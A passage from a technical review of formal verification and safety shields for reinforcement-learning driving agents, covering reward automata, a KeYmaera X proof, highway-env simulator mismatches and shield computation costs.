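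A weighted sum always allows such exchanges if the lower-ranked rewards are large enough or last long enough. A lexicographic order prevents them because the agent compares safety first and considers progress only among options that are equally safe. *LexiSafe* (2026) builds the order into the learning algorithm, which first reduces crashes, then speeding, and only then increases the reward. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) uses five ranks at junctions without traffic lights: safety, risk, lane keeping, progress and comfort. Ranking removes the need for weights, but Abouelazm and colleagues point out that an earlier lexicographic method for urban driving needed a manually chosen threshold for each objective.

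### MoVEMo, a racing experiment from 2018

The idea of verifying reward automata predates Gu's work, although he calls his automata and their verification first attempts. In 2018, Mallozzi, Pardo and colleagues used UPPAAL in *MOVEMO* to verify a reward for a simulated racing driver. They wrote a separate state machine for each goal, such as staying in the middle of the road, keeping to 100 kilometres per hour, avoiding damage and not getting stuck. The verified model had six automata and 21 states in total. UPPAAL checked it for every combination of rounded sensor values within set ranges, and the counterexamples helped them correct mistakes.

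One property required a negative speed reward whenever the car was more than 10 kilometres per hour too slow on a straight road. Another was meant to guarantee a positive total reward for an undamaged car in the centre of the road at nearly the right speed. As printed, its condition requires both a speed error below 10 and a shortfall above 10. If both refer to the same difference in speed, no state can satisfy the condition, so the property holds for any reward function. Gu's queries could succeed for the same reason, for example if the model never lets the car get too close. An existence check such as `E<> !safe` would show whether Qe's condition can occur in the model.

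After verification, the software translated the automata into a monitor written in Java, which observed the car and issued the rewards during training. This avoids the errors that copying the reward by hand could introduce. Mallozzi and colleagues trained agents in TORCS, an open-source racing simulator, until they completed 20 laps, and compared the verified reward with an existing formula based on speed, direction and distance from the centre of the track. The table gives averages over 100 repetitions.

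| | Formula, no opponents | Verified reward, no opponents | Formula, with opponents | Verified reward, with opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | 3.4 | 2.1 | 13.1 | 12.0 |
| Episodes | 302.8 | 146.2 | 1,312.7 | 925.7 |
| In the centre (%) | 60.9 | 83.6 | 47.3 | 61.4 |
| Stuck (%) | 5.3 | 4.6 | 29.7 | 37.2 |

The agents learned in fewer episodes with the verified reward, but with opponents on the track they got stuck more often, even though the reward penalized getting stuck. The comparison can't separate the effects of verification and a more detailed reward, because no agent was trained with the uncorrected version of the same automata.

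### Reward machines with memory and clocks

Outside model checking, researchers usually call such a state machine a reward machine. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) defines it as a tuple ⟨U, u₀, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩, consisting of a finite set of states, an initial state, a rule for changing state when events occur, and a rule that assigns a reward to each change. The machine's state can record past events, so the same action can earn different rewards depending on what happened earlier. Gu's automaton makes little use of this, since its state depends almost entirely on what the car is currently doing.

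A finite machine can't count without limit. At a junction where cars leave in order of arrival, for example, a reward for waiting one's turn has to track how many cars came first. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) adds variables that store such numbers. In one test, an agent on a grid of letters read a number N at A, then had to visit B and C, and then visit D N times. It learned the task for every N up to 10. Machines that used counters instead failed when N was above 3, the highest number their designers had defined. In a separate test with N fixed at 1, an agent that couldn't see the machine's state failed to learn reliably, because identical moves seemed to earn different rewards at random.

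Unlimited memory makes the reward harder to check because a counter without an upper bound gives the model infinitely many states. Donnelly and colleagues warn that standard Q-learning is then not guaranteed to converge, and they kept the number of states finite in their experiments. An exhaustive search would need a similar limit.

Clocks are easier to handle. *About Time* (Roy, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) adds them to reward machines so that a reward can depend on slowing down for three seconds or meeting a deadline. Once a clock passes the largest number in any of the machine's conditions, its exact value no longer affects which conditions are true, so the algorithm can treat all higher values as the same. These machines can also penalize time spent in a state, as Gu's does.

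Gómez Ruiz and colleagues describe events with signal temporal logic, a language for statements about changing quantities, such as "the gap stays above 10 metres for two seconds". It measures whether a drive satisfies the statement and by what margin. But when several machines run together, the total reward is still a weighted sum, and the calculation for the blocked road applies.

### Why a verified reward can still produce a bad driver

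Qe to Qh check the reward in individual states, but the agent maximises the total over a whole drive. In *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the agent earned rewards for obeying traffic rules but none for arriving. As the car neared its destination, it had fewer steps left in which to earn rewards, so the estimated value of its position fell. Checking individual states would have missed this because each reward was as intended.

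Knox and colleagues compare whole drives, which requires no training. In Gu's model, an engineer could specify two plans for the blocked road, waiting behind the lorry and driving into it, and compare their total rewards. If the crash scores higher, the reward function is wrong. Even if waiting scores higher, a third plan may score higher than both.

Even when the best possible policy respects the priorities, the agent may not find it. The collision and arrival queries for a trained policy leave out the order of the objectives, so a policy that brakes harshly to gain a little progress and one that gives up progress for comfort could both pass. An engineer can look for such behaviour by recording the three totals separately:

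`simulate [<=MAXT; 100] {sa, pr, co} under reach`

The check could start with a stretch where progress falls while comfort keeps rising, although the car may just be waiting for another vehicle to pass.

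## A highway benchmark where a safety proof exposed errors in the simulator

Gu's agent learns inside the same UPPAAL model that the queries search, so whatever they prove about the model also holds during training. Many driving agents learn in a separate simulator, and a proof about the model applies to them only as far as the simulator behaves like the model. In 2025, a shared benchmark showed how much the two can differ.

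### One task for several teams

ABZ is a conference on formal methods that describe a system by its states. For its 2025 meeting, Leuschel, Vu and Rutenkolk set a case study in which a neural network drives a car in the highway-env simulator and must not hit other vehicles. They supplied a written specification, a simulator configuration, and trained agents for single-lane and multi-lane roads.

Each kind of road had two agents. The base agent had learned from rewards for speed and keeping right, and from penalties for collisions. The adversarial agent had learned from rewards for colliding, which makes it a hard test for any safeguard.

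One team proved a driving rule safe and then searched its own trained networks for violations. Two others built safeguards that work while the car drives. A fourth entry, *On The Road Again (Safely)* (Betancourt and Castiglioni, 2025), used statistical model checking to examine how well a driving agent withstands disturbances. The teams shared a task but did not all use the same agents, safety rules or length of drive, so their crash counts aren't directly comparable.

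### A proof for drives of any length

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) uses theorem proving rather than model checking. A model checker searches states, while a theorem prover derives a statement from axioms by fixed rules of logic. People usually supply the main ideas, and the program KeYmaera X checks every step. A completed proof covers infinitely many states, but a failed attempt may mean only that nobody has found the right argument yet.

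The statements are in differential dynamic logic, where [α]φ means that φ holds after every possible run of the program α. The program can contain differential equations as well as ordinary instructions, so the proof covers continuous motion directly, including the moments between sensor readings, and needs no integer copy of the car's state.

The model has two cars in a single lane and repeats four steps any number of times:

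- The other car picks any acceleration within its physical limits.
- The ego vehicle picks an acceleration. It may skip this step if its last decision was less than T seconds ago.
- If a car has stopped or reached the top speed V, the model sets any acceleration that would take it past that limit to zero.
- Both cars move according to x′ = v and v′ = a, at most until the ego vehicle's next decision is due.

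T is an upper limit on the ego vehicle's reaction time, so the time between decisions may vary. The vehicle may decide after 0.3 seconds and then after 0.9, and the proof still holds as long as no interval exceeds T. Its brakes always deliver a deceleration of at least b but only sometimes reach the maximum B, while the other car may brake at B at any time.

Suppose the ego vehicle is behind, with a gap g between the bumpers, its own speed v_e and the other car's speed v_o. The proof requires g to be at least zero and allows an acceleration a in three cases:

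- If the ego vehicle brakes at b or harder: g > v_e²/(2b) − v_o²/(2B)
- If it brakes more gently but will stop within T: g > v_e²/(2|a|) − v_o²/(2B)
- Otherwise: g > v_e²/(2b) − v_o²/(2B) + (1 + a/b)(v_e T + ½ a T²)

If the chosen acceleration fails the condition, the ego vehicle has to brake at b or harder. The first case uses b even when the car is braking harder, because the extra force may not last. The final term in the third case is the distance covered before the next decision, plus the change in braking distance from the new speed.

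For the car-following example (b = 5, B = 8 and T = 1), these conditions give the same minimum gaps as before: 15 metres for braking, 35 for holding speed and 44.4, the RSS distance, for accelerating at 2 metres per second squared. The third formula is the RSS formula rearranged, except that RSS always assumes maximum acceleration during the response time, while Prebet and colleagues use the acceleration the controller has just chosen. A controller that brakes whenever the gap is below the RSS distance would slow down at 40 metres, although holding speed is provably safe.

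The proof works by induction. At the start, the gap must be large enough for braking at b to prevent a crash, since no controller could avoid one otherwise. The proof then shows that one round of the four steps preserves this property, allowing for the time since the last decision, so the property holds after any number of rounds. UPPAAL can also prove properties of endless runs, but only for the particular numbers in its model, whereas this proof leaves T, b, B and the car length as symbols and holds for all permitted values.

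KeYmaera X took about three minutes for all eight proofs in the study. This excludes the human work of finding the invariant (the property that every round preserves) and writing the proof scripts, which probably took most of the effort.

A second proof covers the case where the ego vehicle is in front of the other car. The worst case is a rear driver who accelerates as hard as possible up to V, and the fallback is to accelerate away. The model contains only one other car, so neither proof shows what to do with cars both ahead and behind, when one rule may require braking and the other acceleration.

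### Five mismatches with the specification

The condition can be turned into a test on the network's output, and Prebet and colleagues used this test in three ways. A monitor brakes whenever the network picks an action that fails the test. A shield takes the network's highest-rated action among those that pass. A tool called NCubeV searches the network's possible inputs for any that lead to a failing action.

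Before they could apply any of these, they had to check whether the simulator's actions matched their definitions in the specification. Several did not, and more differences emerged later.

| Specification | highway-env as supplied | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Braking slows the car | The "slower" action lowers a target speed, which a separate controller then tries to reach | Use direct commands to brake, hold speed or accelerate, and train new networks |
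| The brakes may deliver as little as b | The car always brakes at full power | Test with weak brakes; for the second network, assume a fixed rate of 5 m/s² |
| The car in front may brake at full force | Other cars rarely brake hard | Give cars a 15 per cent chance of starting an emergency stop in each control round |
| Any start from which braking can prevent a crash | Starts seem to come from a small part of this range | Make 80 per cent of starts satisfy the proof's condition |
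| Continuous motion | Positions advance in discrete steps | Replay suspicious crashes with finer steps |

The first mismatch could reverse the effect of a command. If the car drives at 10 metres per second with a target of 20, "slower" reduces the target only to 15, so the car speeds up. "Faster" can likewise make a car brake. Prebet and colleagues found this by examining the supplied agents by hand. They did not run KeYmaera X on the simulator, but they had to define braking precisely for the formal model, and they could compare the software with that definition.

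The repair could introduce another error. In highway-env's configuration, the acceleration range is two numbers, the minimum and the maximum. If someone enters a list of three accelerations by mistake, the simulator uses values spaced between the first two, so the car may have no action for speeding up.

The unusually gentle traffic comes from the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that physicists developed to study congestion. The model makes simulated traffic flow realistically, but the ego vehicle rarely encounters an emergency stop, so preparing for one brings little benefit.

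Prebet and colleagues concluded in their conference slides that highway-env in its present form is "no reliable basis for training safe car control" networks. They also admit that a mismatch between the formal model and the simulator does not show which one is wrong. Instead of changing the network's actions, they could have built a different formal model around the target speeds. Here the written specification settled the question, but many projects don't have one.

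### Counterexamples in two networks

The first new network had two layers of 256 neurons and learned with the direct commands in an otherwise default environment. Prebet and colleagues tested it 1,000 times in two settings, always starting from a position where braking could prevent a crash. In the braking setting, the front car made an emergency stop and the ego vehicle's brakes delivered only b.

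| Setting | Network alone: reward, crashes | With monitor: reward, crashes | With shield: reward, crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default traffic | 17.63, 0% | 16.72, 0% | 17.63, 0% |
| Front car brakes hard | 5.44, 99.6% | 16.47, 0% | 16.47, 0% |

This network was flawless by the usual standard of testing in the training environment. NCubeV searched the network's inputs for 3.6 hours and found 14,917 counterexample regions, each a set of inputs for which the network's action fails the safety condition. Simulated drives from these regions produced 538 crashes in default traffic, all of which braking would have prevented, and 3,593 crashes when the front car made an emergency stop.

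The 538 crashes are compatible with the thousand drives without a crash. Those drives put the crash rate below about 0.3 per cent, but only for the starting positions that the simulator tends to produce. NCubeV chose starting positions that the specification permits but the simulator seldom or never generates.

The monitor and the shield both prevented every crash in these tests. In default traffic, the monitor reduced the reward by about 5 per cent, while the shield caused no measurable reduction. The monitor always replaces a rejected action with braking, whereas the shield can hold speed if that is safe, which it did in 6.3 per cent of time steps.

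For the second network, Prebet and colleagues applied the repairs to the traffic and the starting positions. They also reduced the network to two layers of 16 neurons, because verification time grows exponentially with network size. The smaller network completed 1,000 drives behind a hard-braking car without a crash. NCubeV still found 11,059 counterexample regions in 1.9 hours, and drives started from those regions produced 4,852 crashes in default traffic and 8,713 with emergency stops.

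The second network was still unsafe, despite better training conditions and another clean test. The figures don't show that it was worse than the first, because the first search covered two cars and the second up to five, and the braking assumptions differed. A count of regions also doesn't measure how often a network fails on the road.

Some of the new crashes seemed to contradict the proof. In 181 cases in default traffic and 40 with emergency stops, the ego vehicle crashed even when it braked as hard as it could from the start. The simulator's step size caused these full-braking crashes, which disappeared with finer steps. In almost all cases, the network's own crash remained.

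If each step moves the car at the speed it had when the step began, this error makes a braking car travel too far by about the distance it would cover in half a step at its initial speed. With 10 steps a second, a car braking from 30 metres per second travels 1.5 metres too far, and one braking from 10 metres per second 0.5 metres too far. If the faster car is behind, the final gap is a metre too short, enough to cause a crash where the proof leaves only half a metre to spare. With 100 steps a second, the gap is 10 centimetres too short. Gu's sense() function errs in the opposite direction, so it can miss a real crash.

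### What checks before training could have caught

All five mismatches are in the simulator or its configuration, so an engineer could find them without training a network. The engineer could command "slower" at many combinations of speed and target, and look for any in which the car accelerates. Recording the traffic for a few thousand simulated seconds would show how often and how hard other cars brake. Comparing the simulator's starting states with the proof's starting condition would show whether they cover the permitted range. To test the step size, the engineer could place the ego vehicle just inside the safe limit and brake fully. The proof rules out a crash in that case, so any crash would be a simulator error.

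Gu's queries Qa to Qd would not have found these errors. They check only one model, and if that model follows the specification, they can all succeed even when the simulator does not follow it. Training inside UPPAAL avoids this problem until the finished policy moves to CommonRoad, which uses a different vehicle model. It does not solve the problem of gentle traffic, though. An agent learns as little about emergency stops from an obstacle that follows a fixed path without braking as it does from vehicles controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model.

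Because Prebet and colleagues discovered the errors late, they had to train new networks and run long searches. They retrained after finding the reversed commands. The problems with traffic and starting positions became clear only after the 3.6-hour search, and fixing them required training another network for up to 40,000 steps, instead of the 20,000 in the supplied setup. The step-size error surfaced after another 1.9 hours of verification, which produced 221 crashes that had to be explained. In a vehicle on the road, the first sign of the traffic problem could have been a collision with a car that stopped suddenly.

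Earlier checks would have avoided part of this work, but the finished network would still have needed verification. The second network was trained with emergency stops and a wider range of starting conditions, yet it still chose unsafe actions in thousands of regions.

### Online model checking as a shield

A safeguard can also run its analysis while the car is driving. TUHH's *Online Model Checking* describes this as a periodic search that starts from the system's current state and looks only a short way ahead. Each search is small, but together the searches cover the whole drive if their time periods overlap.

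Duong Dinh Tran and four colleagues entered a shield of this kind in the ABZ case study. Their project page, FOMAAD's *Enhancing Decision-making Safety in AD Through Online Model Checking*, describes how it works. The learned agent ranks its actions from best to worst, and the shield copies the current positions and speeds into a formal model. Starting with the highest-ranked action, the shield searches for a future state that breaks the safety rule. If it finds one, it tries the next action. It sends the car the first action for which it finds no such state.

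The safety rule is that the time to collision with any other vehicle must never fall below two seconds. Time to collision is the gap between two vehicles divided by their closing speed. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second, 10 metres behind another travelling at 15 metres per second, has a time to collision of two seconds. FOMAAD takes the threshold from Japanese safety standards and United Nations guidelines on collision warnings.

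FOMAAD reports that the shield effectively prevented collisions in tests on one and three lanes and reduced driving efficiency only slightly. Its page gives no counts of crashes or interventions and no computing times. FOMAAD calls the work the first use of online model checking for safety verification in automated driving. That claim depends on a narrow definition, because Pagojus and colleagues had already used Spin during simulated drives in 2021, though to plan overtaking rather than to test a learned agent's choices.

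Looking only a short way ahead keeps the computation small, whereas computing shields in advance for highway-env took up to 50 seconds in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026). But a short lookahead weakens the guarantee. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) observe that methods that analyse actions at runtime mostly guarantee safety only for a limited time.

The car-following example shows what can go wrong. Both cars drive at 20 metres per second, 30 metres apart, and the ego vehicle decides once a second. The shield tests whether the ego vehicle may hold its speed for the next second. This action passes even if the search includes the front car braking at 8 metres per second squared. In that case, the gap after one second is 26 metres and the closing speed is 8 metres per second, so the time to collision is 3.25 seconds.

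By then, the front car needs only 9 more metres to stop. That leaves the ego vehicle 35 metres to stop, but it needs 40. Every action the shield can choose at the next check leads to a crash, although each state so far has satisfied the two-second rule. The action would have failed the proof's condition immediately, since holding speed requires more than 35 metres. Traffic that seldom brakes hard will rarely expose this weakness, so good results in highway-env are not evidence that the shield lacks it.

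### Runtime enforcement from Bergamo

In *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*, Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues put a small set of rules between the supplied agents and the car. The basic rule replaces the agent's action with "slower" whenever the gap is at or below the RSS distance. A stricter version, "super safe", always assumes that the ego vehicle is at top speed and the car ahead is stationary. Another version also makes the car speed up when the gap is much larger than necessary, and a fourth adds a move to the lane on the right when it is free.

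They tested each combination of agent, road and rules in 50 drives of up to 100 seconds. The table gives the results for one decision a second. Each computing time is the average total for a drive divided by its 100 decisions.

| Road and agent | Rules | Crashes in 50 drives | Distance (km) | Decisions changed | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lane, base | None | 0 | 0.97 | – | – |
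| One lane, base | Super safe | 0 | 0.08 | 15% | 7 ms |
| One lane, base | RSS | 0 | 0.89 | 21% | 22 ms |
| One lane, base | RSS, speed up | 0 | 1.44 | 40% | 24 ms |
| One lane, adversarial | None | 50 | 0.08 | – | – |
| One lane, adversarial | RSS | 0 | 1.47 | 51% | 29 ms |
| Three lanes, base | None | 4 | 1.97 | – | – |
| Three lanes, base | RSS, speed up, keep right | 0 | 2.01 | 49% | 22 ms |
| Three lanes, adversarial | None | 50 | 0.35 | – | – |
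| Three lanes, adversarial | RSS, speed up, keep right | 1 | 1.97 | 50% | 22 ms |

Across all tests, including those with two decisions a second, there were 210 crashes in 400 drives without the rules and one in 800 drives with them. The adversarial agent caused 200 of the 210. For the base agent, the rules reduced its crashes from 10 to zero, and all 10 had happened in tests with three lanes.

The basic rule reduced the distance the base agent travelled on a single lane by about 8 per cent. The super-safe version reduced it by 92 per cent, because the car dropped so far back that it lost sight of the vehicle ahead. The rules are inactive when no vehicle is visible in front, and the base agent then slowed to a stop by itself. Telling the car to speed up fixed this, but the rules were then overriding two decisions in five.

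The highest average computing time was 6.07 seconds for a drive with 200 decisions, or about 30 milliseconds per decision, which is short compared with a decision period of half a second or more. Bombarda and colleagues call the overhead negligible. That is fair for a car on the road, although the slowest individual decisions matter more there than the average. In a simulator that runs faster than real time, the same 6.07 seconds made up almost a third of the total time, which would noticeably slow training if the rules were active throughout.

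Before any driving took place, Bombarda and colleagues used the model checker nuXmv to prove, for example, that the output is "slower" whenever the gap is at or below the RSS distance. This confirms that the software follows its rule, but it does not prove that the rule prevents collisions. The KeYmaera X proof does establish this for its own condition. The nuXmv proof also covers only the command, not the car's response to it. Prebet and colleagues discovered that "slower" could briefly make the car accelerate with the target speeds that the supplied agents had trained on, and the same could have happened here if the simulator used those speeds. The low crash count suggests that repeated commands usually brought the speed down in time.

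### Faults found and crashes prevented

The single-lane base agent shows the limits of judging safety by crashes. It had no crashes in 100 drives without any rules, so the enforcer had none to prevent, and the tests could not show whether the agent would have braked for an emergency stop. The similar network that Prebet and colleagues trained had an equally clean record until NCubeV examined it. An enforcer's log can hint at unsafe behavior, and here the basic rule changed a fifth of the base agent's decisions. But the RSS distance assumes maximum acceleration, so some of those decisions may have been safe.

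Both kinds of runtime safeguard can work without anyone knowing why a network is unsafe. The proof-based monitor prevented the crashes of a network with 14,917 counterexample regions, without retraining. A developer who saw only that result could reasonably release the system without learning that the training traffic was too gentle.

The one crash under the Bergamo rules happened because the ego vehicle, which makes a decision only once a second, detected a car directly ahead too late to brake. The ego vehicle receives the positions of only the four nearest vehicles in front. On three lanes, those four can all be in other lanes, and a car directly ahead then stays invisible until the ego vehicle has overtaken one of them. The single-lane proof assumes that the other car's position and speed are known, so checking that model could not have revealed the fault.

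Bombarda and colleagues doubled the decision rate and saw no crash in 100 further drives. A crash rate of one in 50 would still produce 100 drives without a crash about 13 per cent of the time, so this is weaker evidence than it looks. Faster decisions also don't remove the blind spot. A check before training could look for it by testing whether the nearest car in the ego vehicle's own lane can ever be missing from the list of observed vehicles.

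## What shields cost and achieve in other driving studies

Gu's shield for a single left turn took 34.8 seconds to compute, and the traffic in his model followed a fixed path. Other researchers have built driving shields from probabilistic models of traffic, equations of motion, and simulated runs. Some compute the shield before training, as Gu does, and others compute it while the car drives.

### A junction with a car and a pedestrian

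In *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving*, Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues (2019) trained an agent to turn left at a junction without traffic lights. The agent had to avoid another car, a pedestrian, or both, and it could brake hard, brake moderately, hold its speed or accelerate.

Their model was a Markov decision process, which gives the probability of every possible next state for each state and action. The pedestrian's speed varied at random, and the other car followed simple traffic rules with random changes to its acceleration. Before training, Bouton and colleagues calculated the highest achievable probability of reaching the goal without a collision. They repeated this update until the numbers settled:

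P(s, a) ← Σ Pr(s′ | s, a) · max P(s′, a′)

The sum is over all next states s′, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. P is 1 in goal states and 0 after a collision. The shield permits an action if its P is above 0.9999. If no action passes, the agent must take the one with the highest P.

After rounding positions to 2 metres and vehicle speeds to 2 metres per second, the model had 204 states for the ego vehicle, 793 for the other car and 145 for the pedestrian. That makes about 162,000 combined states for the two cars and more than 23 million for all three road users. Bouton and colleagues avoided the larger model by computing one shield for the other car and one for the pedestrian, then permitting only the actions that both shields allow. If there are no such actions, the ego vehicle brakes hard. Using separate shields ignores how the other car and the pedestrian affect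 each other, so the ego vehicle cannot, for example, take advantage of the car yielding to the pedestrian. The paper gives no computing time.

The table shows the results of 10,000 simulations, with the collision rate first and the average number of time steps to the goal second. In the last column, the agent picks at random among the permitted actions.

| Traffic | No shield | Shield | Shield, random choice |
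|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.63%, 22.7 | 0%, 17.2 | 0%, 77.1 |
| Car | 0.20%, 14.8 | 0%, 22.4 | 0%, 76.3 |
| Both | 0.96%, 22.2 | 0%, 28.5 | 0%, 87.3 |

The random agent was as safe as the trained one but took about three to four times as long, so the shield kept both agents safe and learning made the trained one faster. The shield made the trained agent slower when there was another car on the road, but the shielded agent was faster when there was only a pedestrian, perhaps because the penalty for collisions had made the unshielded one too cautious. When Bouton and colleagues raised that penalty to 5, the unshielded agent never left its starting position.

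They write that the trained policy is guaranteed to meet the chosen probability, which is too strong, because limiting the risk of each action does not keep the whole crossing within the same limit. Over 28 actions, each at the limit of 0.01 per cent, the risk could reach about 0.28 per cent. The simulations cannot rule this out completely. Even a policy with exactly the intended risk would complete 10,000 crossings without a crash only 37 per cent of the time, so a crash-free result is weak evidence of whether the true risk is slightly above or below the limit. The model also assumes that the ego vehicle knows which way the other car will turn.

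### Correcting actions in 2,000 CommonRoad scenes

A shield can also make the smallest possible correction to an action instead of rejecting it. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis* (Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues, 2022) does this while the car drives. The shield calculates where each available action could take the car within the next 0.8 seconds, allowing for bounded errors in the model. It excludes the actions that could lead to a collision and selects the remaining action closest to the agent's choice.

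Suppose the ego vehicle is driving straight ahead at 10 metres per second and keeps a constant acceleration a for 0.8 seconds. It travels 8 + 0.32a metres, with an error of up to 0.1 metres. If another vehicle could be 8.5 metres ahead, the shield requires

8 + 0.32a + 0.1 < 8.5

The acceleration must therefore stay below 1.25 metres per second squared. If the agent selects 3, the shield reduces it to just under 1.25, whereas a shield that always replaces unsafe actions with braking would slow the car down.

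A program called SPOT calculates every area that each of the other road users could occupy without breaking traffic rules, so the guarantee does not cover a driver who ignores a red light.

Kochdumper and colleagues trained an agent without the shield and tested it on 2,000 CommonRoad scenes. The shield reduced collisions from 10 to 0 and raised the number of scenes in which the car reached its goal from 1,907 to 1,925. Finding the closest safe action took 0.043 seconds on average, about a tenth of the 0.4 seconds between plans. A version that merged similar constraints took 0.035 seconds and reached the goal in one fewer scene. Both versions used 60 sets of reachable positions computed in advance.

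Preventing collisions can account for at most 10 of the 18 additional goals, so the shield must also have helped in some scenes where the agent had failed without crashing. Even with the shield, 75 scenes ended without a collision or a successful arrival.

The basic guarantee covers only 0.8 seconds, so a permitted action can still make a later crash unavoidable, as with FOMAAD's short lookahead. Kochdumper and colleagues propose adding a fail-safe planner or requiring every plan to end with the vehicle safely stopped.

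The study tested shielding during training only on a simulated drone. The shielded agent needed 400,000 training steps, compared with 2 million for an agent that received penalties for entering unsafe areas. The penalised agent still entered unsafe areas after training.

In another test, Kochdumper and colleagues put the shield on a small physical racing car with a top speed of 0.5 metres per second. The car hit an obstacle without the shield, but drove round it and reached the goal when the shield was on. Each correction took 0.14 seconds on average on the car's own computer. They set the model's error bounds to cover the deviations measured in recorded drives of the real car.

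### How UPPAAL Coshy builds a shield

UPPAAL Coshy computes a shield before training and, unlike Gu's symbolic search, works directly with differential equations. The car-following example shows how. Suppose Ego and Front each drive at less than 30 metres per second, and the engineer enters this query:

`strategy safe = acontrol: A[] gap > 0 { gap[-10, 100]:110, ve[0, 30]:30, vf[0, 30]:30 }`

The keyword `acontrol` requests an approximate strategy. The braces give the range of each variable and the number of intervals. Coshy then proceeds in four steps:

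1. It divides the state space into cells. Here each cell covers one metre of gap and one metre per second of each car's speed, which gives 99,000 cells.
2. It simulates every action from a regular pattern of states in each cell until Ego's next decision, and records the cell where each run ends. Three values per variable give 27 starting states per cell. With three actions, that is about 8 million runs.
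3. It solves a safety game. It keeps the cells where every sampled state is safe, then removes any cell in which every action can lead out of the remaining set. It repeats this until nothing changes. The shield permits the actions that lead only to the cells that are left.
4. A separate program, CAAP, merges neighbouring cells with the same permitted actions into larger boxes and stores them as a decision tree. This changes none of the shield's decisions.

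Suppose both cars drive at 20 metres per second with a gap of 20 metres, and Ego decides once a second. If Ego holds its speed while Front brakes hard, the run ends in a cell from which Ego can no longer avoid a crash. The safety game eventually removes that cell, so the shield forbids holding speed in the starting cell.

None of the four models in *Uppaal Coshy* is a driving task. They are a ball that a player must keep bouncing, a voltage converter, a walk that must finish before time runs out, and a water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry.

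| Model | Time for the shield (s) | Cells | Time to compress (s) | Boxes after compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 218 | 1,430,000 | 53 | 2,972 |
| Voltage converter | 1,430 | 136,800 | 21 | 571 |
| Random walk | 82 | 40,000 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Water tank | 0.1 | 168 | 0.1 | 24 |

The voltage converter took longer than the ball despite having a tenth as many cells, partly because its actions have such random results that Coshy repeated each simulation 20 times.

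Choosing better variables can save far more time than using a faster computer. When the grid used the ball's energy instead of its height, 1,300 cells were enough and the shield took five seconds to compute. For car following, a promising variable is the gap minus the difference between the two cars' stopping distances, which directly measures how much room Ego has left.

This method is fast, but it doesn't prove that the shield is safe, because the simulations can miss a transition. Suppose Front makes an emergency stop in 1 per cent of decision periods. With 20 repetitions from each of the 27 starting states, the chance of never seeing a stop from a given cell and action is 0.99⁵⁴⁰, or 0.44 per cent. About 1,300 of the 297,000 pairs of cell and action would therefore have no emergency stop in the data, and the shield could permit an unsafe action there. *Uppaal Coshy* recommends testing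 the finished shield with statistical model checking. For the ball, 10,000 runs without a safety violation put the risk of one below 0.053 per cent with 99 per cent confidence.

The grid can also introduce errors. Coshy treats everything outside the given ranges as a single cell, which the engineer can declare safe. That makes sense for a gap above 100 metres, but if the range for the gap started at zero, a collision would also fall outside it and count as safe. The query therefore starts the range at −10. Leaving out a variable is risky too, because Coshy fixes it at its initial value. Without Front's speed in the grid, Coshy would compute the shield as if Front had the same starting speed at every decision.

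### Highways and a parking lot

*Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* computes shields before training by exhaustively analysing a simplified highway. The agent has to reach the end of the road without crashing and earns rewards for its choice of lane. The shields require a distance of 20 metres from other vehicles and allow no risk. The researchers varied the number of lanes and whether the agent could change its speed.

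| Lanes | Ego vehicle's speed | Time for the shield (s) | Entries in the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Fixed | 0.1 | 358 |
| 2 | Variable | 0.7 | 3,553 |
| 3 | Fixed | 2.7 | 8,355 |
| 3 | Variable | 50 | 232,216 |

When speed could vary, adding a third lane made the shield about 65 times as large and made it take about 70 times as long to compute. Adding a fourth lane or more traffic could therefore increase the computation time from seconds to hours.

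On three lanes with variable speed, the agent crashed a few times during training even though the shield was set to allow no risk. The researchers attribute the crashes to inaccuracies in their model of the road. They had already added the agent's previous action to the model because the car's speed in highway-env can depend on that action. This dependence probably comes from the target speeds that had caused trouble for Prebet and colleagues.

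The main purpose of the study was to make shields understandable. One decision tree classifies each state by whether all, some or no actions are acceptably safe, or whether the car has already violated the safety rule. A second tree shows which actions the shield permits, and a third shows how a forbidden action could lead to a violation. An engineer could use these trees to find modelling errors. For instance, if a tree shows that the shield permits lane changes beside another car, the model probably has the wrong vehicle length or position.

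*Towards Responsible AI* applies a probabilistic shield to valet parking, where a driverless car must avoid pedestrians in a parking lot. The shield comes from a Markov decision process with separate models of the car and the pedestrian. The thesis first tests the car model against a simulated vehicle, then compares the shield with automatic emergency braking. A probabilistic shield can intervene earlier than emergency braking, which responds when a collision is close. For example, it can intervene when a pedestrian at the edge of the lane might step out. But it needs a realistic estimate of how often pedestrians step out, which testing the car model does not provide.

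### When a shield is safe only on paper

The crashes on the three-lane highway illustrate the main objection to shields, that errors in a shield's model become errors in the shield. A wrong sensing period alone can cause a crash.

Suppose an engineer computes a shield for Ego on the assumption that new sensor readings and decisions come every half second. At 20 metres per second, the shield permits Ego to hold its speed if the gap is more than 25 metres. In the real car, new readings arrive only once a second. Ego is 26 metres behind Front when Front begins to brake at 8 metres per second squared, just after a reading. Half a second later, the shield still has the old reading and permits Ego to hold its speed again. When the next reading arrives, Ego has travelled 20 metres and is 31 metres from the point where Front will stop. Ego needs 40 metres to stop, so it hits Front at about 9.5 metres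 per second, or 34 kilometres per hour.

The proof behind this shield is correct, and tests in the same model would show no collisions. Qa, the check for drift, would not reveal the error either, because it simulates the sensing period the engineer entered. To find the error, the engineer has to measure the period on the car.

Some errors are easier to allow for. Kochdumper and colleagues widened their model until it covered the deviations they had recorded. *Towards Responsible AI* handles delayed observations with shields that allow for the worst that could have happened since the last observation. Two recent methods extend this idea to unknown probabilities and unreliable perception.

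### Robust shielding for uncertain probabilities

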